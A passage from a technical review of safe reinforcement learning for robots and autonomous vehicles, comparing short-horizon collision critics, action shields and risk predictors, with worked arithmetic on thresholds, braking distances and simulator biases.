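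The greater loss with a learned critic is the safety guarantee. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019) computed its safe set from a simple model of a quadrotor. The framework took control only when the guarantee required it or when new observations cast doubt on the model, and the quadrotor learned to fly by trial and error without crashing. This required a usable model with few dimensions. A network can handle many more, but an error where its value is near zero can make a state from which collision is unavoidable appear safe. Jiang and colleagues judged their learned boundary by whether it shifted sensibly with speed and heading, and did not compare it with an exact solution. They leave moving obstacles and unfamiliar manoeuvres to future work.

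Checking the network's output can recover some of the guarantee. *Certifiable Deep Learning for Reachability Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proposes two ways to certify states from which a learned policy will reach its goal without failing. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) treats the learned policy's output as untrusted advice and adds a supervising controller, so that safety no longer depends on the network being right.

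## Checking planned motions a few steps ahead

A reachability critic has to estimate whether a car can avoid a collision indefinitely. Kahn and colleagues' collision predictor had an easier task because it predicted only a second or two ahead. Three systems from 2026 also predict danger over a short horizon and use the prediction to shape the next motion.

### Telling the policy what the critic rejected

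Guo, Ye and colleagues, in *CorrectionPlanner*, present a planner that drives in half-second pieces. It chooses each piece, called a motion token, from a vocabulary of 1,024. One planning step goes as follows:

1. The policy proposes a token.
2. A collision critic estimates how likely the token is to lead to a collision within the next five steps, or 2.5 seconds.
3. If the estimate is above 0.75, the planner adds the token to a list of rejected ones, and the policy proposes again with the whole list as an extra input.
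4. The planner stops when a token passes, or after five corrections.

The policy and the world model, a network that predicts how other road users will move, first learn by imitating recorded traffic. The policy then practises inside the world model, with rewards for progress and safety, and these practice drives supply the critic's data. The program labels each step by whether a collision follows within five steps and trains the critic as a classifier. Training uses only the tokens that the planner carried out, so the critic estimates the risk of a motion assuming that the planner will keep correcting itself.

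Because collisions are rare, the program discards safe examples until both classes are the same size, which inflates the critic's output. If collisions follow 2% of steps, balancing multiplies the odds by 49, and an output of 0.75 corresponds to a real probability of about 6%. The threshold is therefore something to tune, and it doesn't set a limit on risk. Guo and colleagues tried three values, with these results when converted to counts per 100 collisions:

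| Threshold | Collisions detected | False alarms | Average warning | Collision rate | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 93 | 350 | 3.7 s | 1.47% | 77.5% |
| 0.75 | 74 | 35 | 2.1 s | 1.68% | 94.2% |
| 0.80 | 31 | 5 | 1.0 s | 2.00% | 94.7% |

At 0.70, the average warning time was longer than the 2.5 seconds covered by the labels, so the critic often flagged situations that counted as safe in its training.

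### Correcting compared with drawing again

SQRL's filter draws its samples from an unchanged policy. If a policy gives 90% of its probability to entering a junction too fast and 10% to braking, the chance that the first proposal and five fresh draws are all too fast is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If the policy instead brakes half the time once it has a rejected token as input, the chance is 0.9 × 0.5⁵, or 2.8%.

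Guo and colleagues compared the two approaches in Waymax, a driving simulator, with traffic that reacted to the car, and on nuPlan, a collection of recorded city driving:

| Method | Collisions, Waymax | Collisions, nuPlan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary policy, no checks | 2.21% | 2.39% |
| Ordinary policy, redrawing rejected tokens | 2.09% | 2.39% |
| Ordinary policy, best of 10 trajectories | 2.14% | 2.37% |
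| CorrectionPlanner, corrections switched off | 2.20% | 2.45% |
| CorrectionPlanner | 1.68% | 2.04% |

Corrections cut collisions by 24% in Waymax and 17% on nuPlan. Redrawing cut them by 5% in Waymax and made no difference on nuPlan, although progress was nearly the same as with corrections. The paper's headline figure is a reduction of over 20% for CorrectionPlanner compared with the best earlier planner in Waymax. The reduction was 29% when the other vehicles reacted and just under 20% when they replayed their recorded paths.

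The policy has to practise making corrections during training. When it was trained by imitation alone, corrections lowered the Waymax rate only from 2.34% to 2.31%. The full list of rejected tokens also matters, since a version that received only the latest one had a rate of 2.01%. Corrections helped less on unfamiliar data. They lowered the rate for a planner trained on nuPlan and tested in Waymax from 2.93% to 2.62%, a reduction of 11%.

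### Changing an action as little as possible

A robot with continuous actions can use the gradient of its critic to find a better action directly. Ju, Peters and Arenz do this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*. They tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, and counted falls, so their results are only indirect evidence about collisions.

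The critic estimates the probability that the robot will not fall in the next H steps. Five networks each predict this probability, and the safety value is the average of the two lowest predictions (the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at 40%). For example, predictions of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 give a safety value of 0.5.

The shield tries to keep this value above a margin of 0.5. At each step, the value may lose at most half of its distance from the margin. It can fall from 0.9 to 0.7, then to 0.6 and 0.55, but it should never cross 0.5. If it is already down to 0.3, the next action has to raise it to at least 0.4. (The paper uses one symbol for both the probability and the network's raw score. A raw score of 0.5 would be a probability of 0.62.)

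When a proposed action falls short of this requirement, the shield applies the smallest change that should meet it:

new action = proposed action + a × shortfall / (|a|² + σ²/λ)

Here, a lists how much the safety value rises with each component of the action, σ is the spread of the five predictions, and λ is a constant set to 1,000. Suppose a = (0.3, 0.4), the required value is 0.7, and the predicted value is 0.6. If the networks agree, the change is (0.3, 0.4) × 0.1 / 0.25 = (0.12, 0.16), which raises the value by exactly 0.1 if the critic is linear over that distance.

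The σ term makes the correction smaller when the networks disagree, which is odd for a safety device. But with λ at 1,000, the term is at most about 0.00025, so it matters only where the critic is nearly flat. With a slope of 0.01, the same shortfall would require a change of 10 without the term and 2.9 with the term at its maximum.

### Why the gradients pass through the shield

The policy learns with PPO, a common on-policy method, so frequent corrections can distort its updates. Large corrections also make the straight-line estimate less accurate. Ju and colleagues therefore penalise the squared distance between the policy's average action and the corrected action. They pass gradients through the shield's formula, so the gradients include the effect of the policy's proposed action on the corrected one.

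During training, a policy adds random noise to its actions. If the program treated the executed action as a fixed target, the penalty would pull the policy towards its own noise. Instead, the executed action moves with the proposed one wherever the shield changes nothing, so the penalty doesn't alter the policy there. Where the shield does change the action, the gradient points along a, the direction that increases safety.

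Training took place on flat ground. The tests added uneven ground, pushes up to twice as strong as in training, and large random errors in the actions. Plain PPO's success rate collapsed even when the action errors were infrequent. A shield that constrained only the next step did better, and the new shield generally did best, especially on uneven ground. Of the horizons tested (1, 10, 25 and 50 steps), 25 steps, or half a second, worked best, while 50 made the shield too cautious. The paper's list of settings gives the horizon H as 5, so it is unclear which horizon produced the main results.

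Ju and colleagues also compared their critic with one modelled on SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor. On flat ground, their critic warned of falls 30 steps ahead on average, compared with 12. It missed 8% of falls instead of 17%, but raised false alarms in 7.4% of safe episodes instead of 1.6%. The paper gives an accuracy of about 62% for both critics. For their own critic, this is inconsistent with the reported error rates, which imply an accuracy of about 92%, unless the authors counted accuracy differently.

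### A drone that predicts close encounters

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter*, use a short-range prediction as an input to the policy. In simulation, the program knows each obstacle's position p and velocity v relative to the drone. Assuming that v stays constant, it calculates when the two will be closest and how far apart they will be:

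t = −(p · v) / |v|²

d = |p + t × v|

It limits t to a short horizon. If d is smaller than a safety radius r, the risk is

e^(−αt) × (1 − d/r)²

and otherwise it is zero. Suppose that a pedestrian is 4 metres ahead and 0.3 metres to the side, and the gap ahead is closing at 2 m/s. The closest approach is then 2 seconds away, at 0.3 metres. With r = 1 metre and α = 0.5, the risk is 0.37 × 0.49 = 0.18. One second later it is 0.30.

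A network learns to predict this risk in 34 directions, using the last 15 depth images, and the policy receives the prediction along with its other inputs. The reward includes a penalty for the true risk, but nothing blocks a dangerous motion.

In simulated corridors with obstacles moving at 1 to 5 m/s, the drone succeeded in 95% of flights among 10 static and 10 moving obstacles, and in 55% among 25 of each. The best earlier method reached 90% and 40%, although it had a laser scanner that covered all directions and the new drone had only a forward camera. Removing the risk prediction lowered the new drone's success from 55% to 40% with 25 of each, and from 50% to 30% among 35 moving obstacles. Each setting had 20 flights, so across these two settings the drone succeeded in 21 of 40 flights with risk prediction and 14 of 40 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

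The same policy then flew a real drone through a forest, among stacked boxes and past pedestrians, without further training. When one pedestrian stepped out from behind an obstacle, the drone braked to a hover and then flew around them. Mei and colleagues don't give a success rate for these flights, so the flights are evidence that the policy can transfer to a real drone, but they don't show how reliably it does. The risk formula assumes constant velocity, so it does not capture the risk from a pedestrian who is about to turn into the drone's path.

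### Direct labels and chains of estimates

All three predictors learn from targets that the program can calculate without using the network, so their errors don't feed back into the targets, as can happen with an open-ended critic. *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis, Chan and colleagues, 2019) avoids this feedback by learning a separate value function for each horizon. The five-step function learns from the four-step one, and so on down to the zero-step function, which is known exactly. A program that needs only the longest horizon can skip the others and learn from the recorded outcome, as the classifiers above do.

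The experiments in *λ-Reachability* give an idea of what chains of estimates cost. A critic had to warn when a Unitree G1 humanoid was going to lose its balance or be hit by a ball. Its training target was the worst safety signal over a random number of recorded steps, usually combined with the critic's own estimate for the state after them. The table shows how much of the possible warning time the critic provided, and how many doomed states it rated as safe:

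| Recorded steps per target (nominal average) | Warning time, simulation | Doomed states rated safe, simulation | Warning time, real robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24% | 60% | 41% |
| 2 | 45% | 48% | 49% |
| 20 | 99% | 9% | 72% |
| 100 | 99% | 6% | 74% |
| Whole run, no estimates | 100% | 2% | 80% |

Fisac and colleagues' discounted equation, which looks one step ahead, provided 23% of the warning time in simulation and 14% on the real robot. Training lasted only 2,000 updates, which puts one-step methods at a disadvantage because they pass information about a failure back only one step at a time. More training might have narrowed the gap.

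Targets with fewer recorded steps sometimes worked better. When the real robot only had to keep its balance, targets with an average of 2 recorded steps gave 84% of the warning time, compared with 81% for 100 steps. The paper suggests that noisy sensors made the distant future harder to predict.

### How far ahead a horizon reaches

A critic with a horizon of T seconds covers a distance of speed × T. The table compares this with a car's stopping distance, for a horizon of 2.5 seconds and a delay of half a second before the brakes act:

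| Speed | Covered by the horizon | Needed when braking at 8 m/s² | Needed when braking at 3 m/s² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m/s | 25 m | 11 m | 22 m |
| 20 m/s | 50 m | 35 m | **77 m** |
| 30 m/s | 75 m | 71 m | **165 m** |

The distance covered by the horizon grows in proportion to speed, but the braking distance grows with the square of speed. The horizon is therefore long enough only at speeds up to 2 × braking × (T − delay), which is 32 m/s on a dry road and 12 m/s on a slippery one. These figures assume that the critic warns as soon as the obstacle comes within the horizon. With CorrectionPlanner's average warning of 2.1 seconds, the limit on a dry road falls to about 26 m/s.

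Guo and colleagues found that extending the horizon from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds lowered the collision rate from 2.19% to 1.68%. Extending it to 3.5 seconds lowered the rate only slightly more, to 1.63%, but progress fell from 94.2% to 91.4%.

A planner that must prove it has a way out needs a longer horizon, because its plan has to include the stop itself. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, point out that a car's planning horizon never has to exceed the time the car takes to stop. From 20 m/s, that is 2.5 seconds on the dry road and 6.7 seconds on the slippery one. *Bridging the Gap Between Safety and Real-Time Performance in Receding-Horizon Trajectory Design* (2018) adds the time needed to compute a new plan to the stopping time. The robot in that study took about 1.5 seconds to stop from 1.25 m/s, so with half a second for planning it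 would need a horizon of 2 seconds.

According to *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019), sensor range must also be at least the relative speed multiplied by the sum of the horizon and the planning time, plus a small allowance for size and error. Two cars driving towards each other, each at 20 m/s, close a 100-metre gap in 2.5 seconds. CorrectionPlanner's policy and world model relate vehicles to one another only within a radius of 60, presumably in metres. If its critic has the same limit, it can react to such a car only 1.5 seconds before impact, even if its labels cover a longer horizon.

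### Errors in the imagined traffic

A predictive model's errors also build up over a longer horizon, since each prediction becomes the input to the next. Suppose a model's error in another car's speed grows by 0.1 m/s every half second. The position error is then 0.75 metres after five steps and 2.75 metres after ten. Thomas and colleagues keep their imagined runs to ten steps for this reason. Model error can affect the shield even over a single step. Ju and colleagues tried a version that calculated the next state with a simulator set to normal conditions. On uneven ground with strong pushes, this version predicted a sharp drop in safety that didn't happen and changed the robot's actions needlessly.

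CorrectionPlanner's critic does not run a model of the world while driving, but it learned from collisions in one. If the simulated drivers give way too readily, the critic will learn that pushing in is safe, and if they never give way, it will learn to be too cautious. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual tests of traffic models miss such faults because the model controls every vehicle, including the self-driving car, and can coordinate them to avoid a crash. They collected 2,636 scenes in which the car departs from its recorded path and other road users have to respond. When the others replayed their recorded paths instead, they collided with the car in 83% of the scenes.

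Recorded traffic also contains very few crashes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two video prediction models on dashcam footage from just before real accidents. The models often generated video without the crash, because nearly every dangerous moment in their training data had ended safely. Adding more than 6,000 clips of real crashes to the training data, with extra weight on the image regions around other road users, made a new model better at anticipating collisions. CorrectionPlanner's world model predicts movements instead of images, and its policy can cause crashes during practice that no recording contains. But the other drivers in those crashes still behave as people do in traffic that mostly ends safely.

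*SAFER* (2026) collects the missing failures in CARLA, another driving simulator. Partly trained agents make recoverable mistakes there, and an expert labels every state they reach. A world model trained on this data predicts collision probabilities for a planner. On 76 routes, using these probabilities raised the planner's driving score by 0.08, mainly by preventing collisions with pedestrians. Adapting the system while it drove added another 0.07. With both, the planner scored 0.77, compared with 0.65 for the imitation-trained policy alone. Without either, it would therefore have scored about 0.62, slightly worse than the policy alone.
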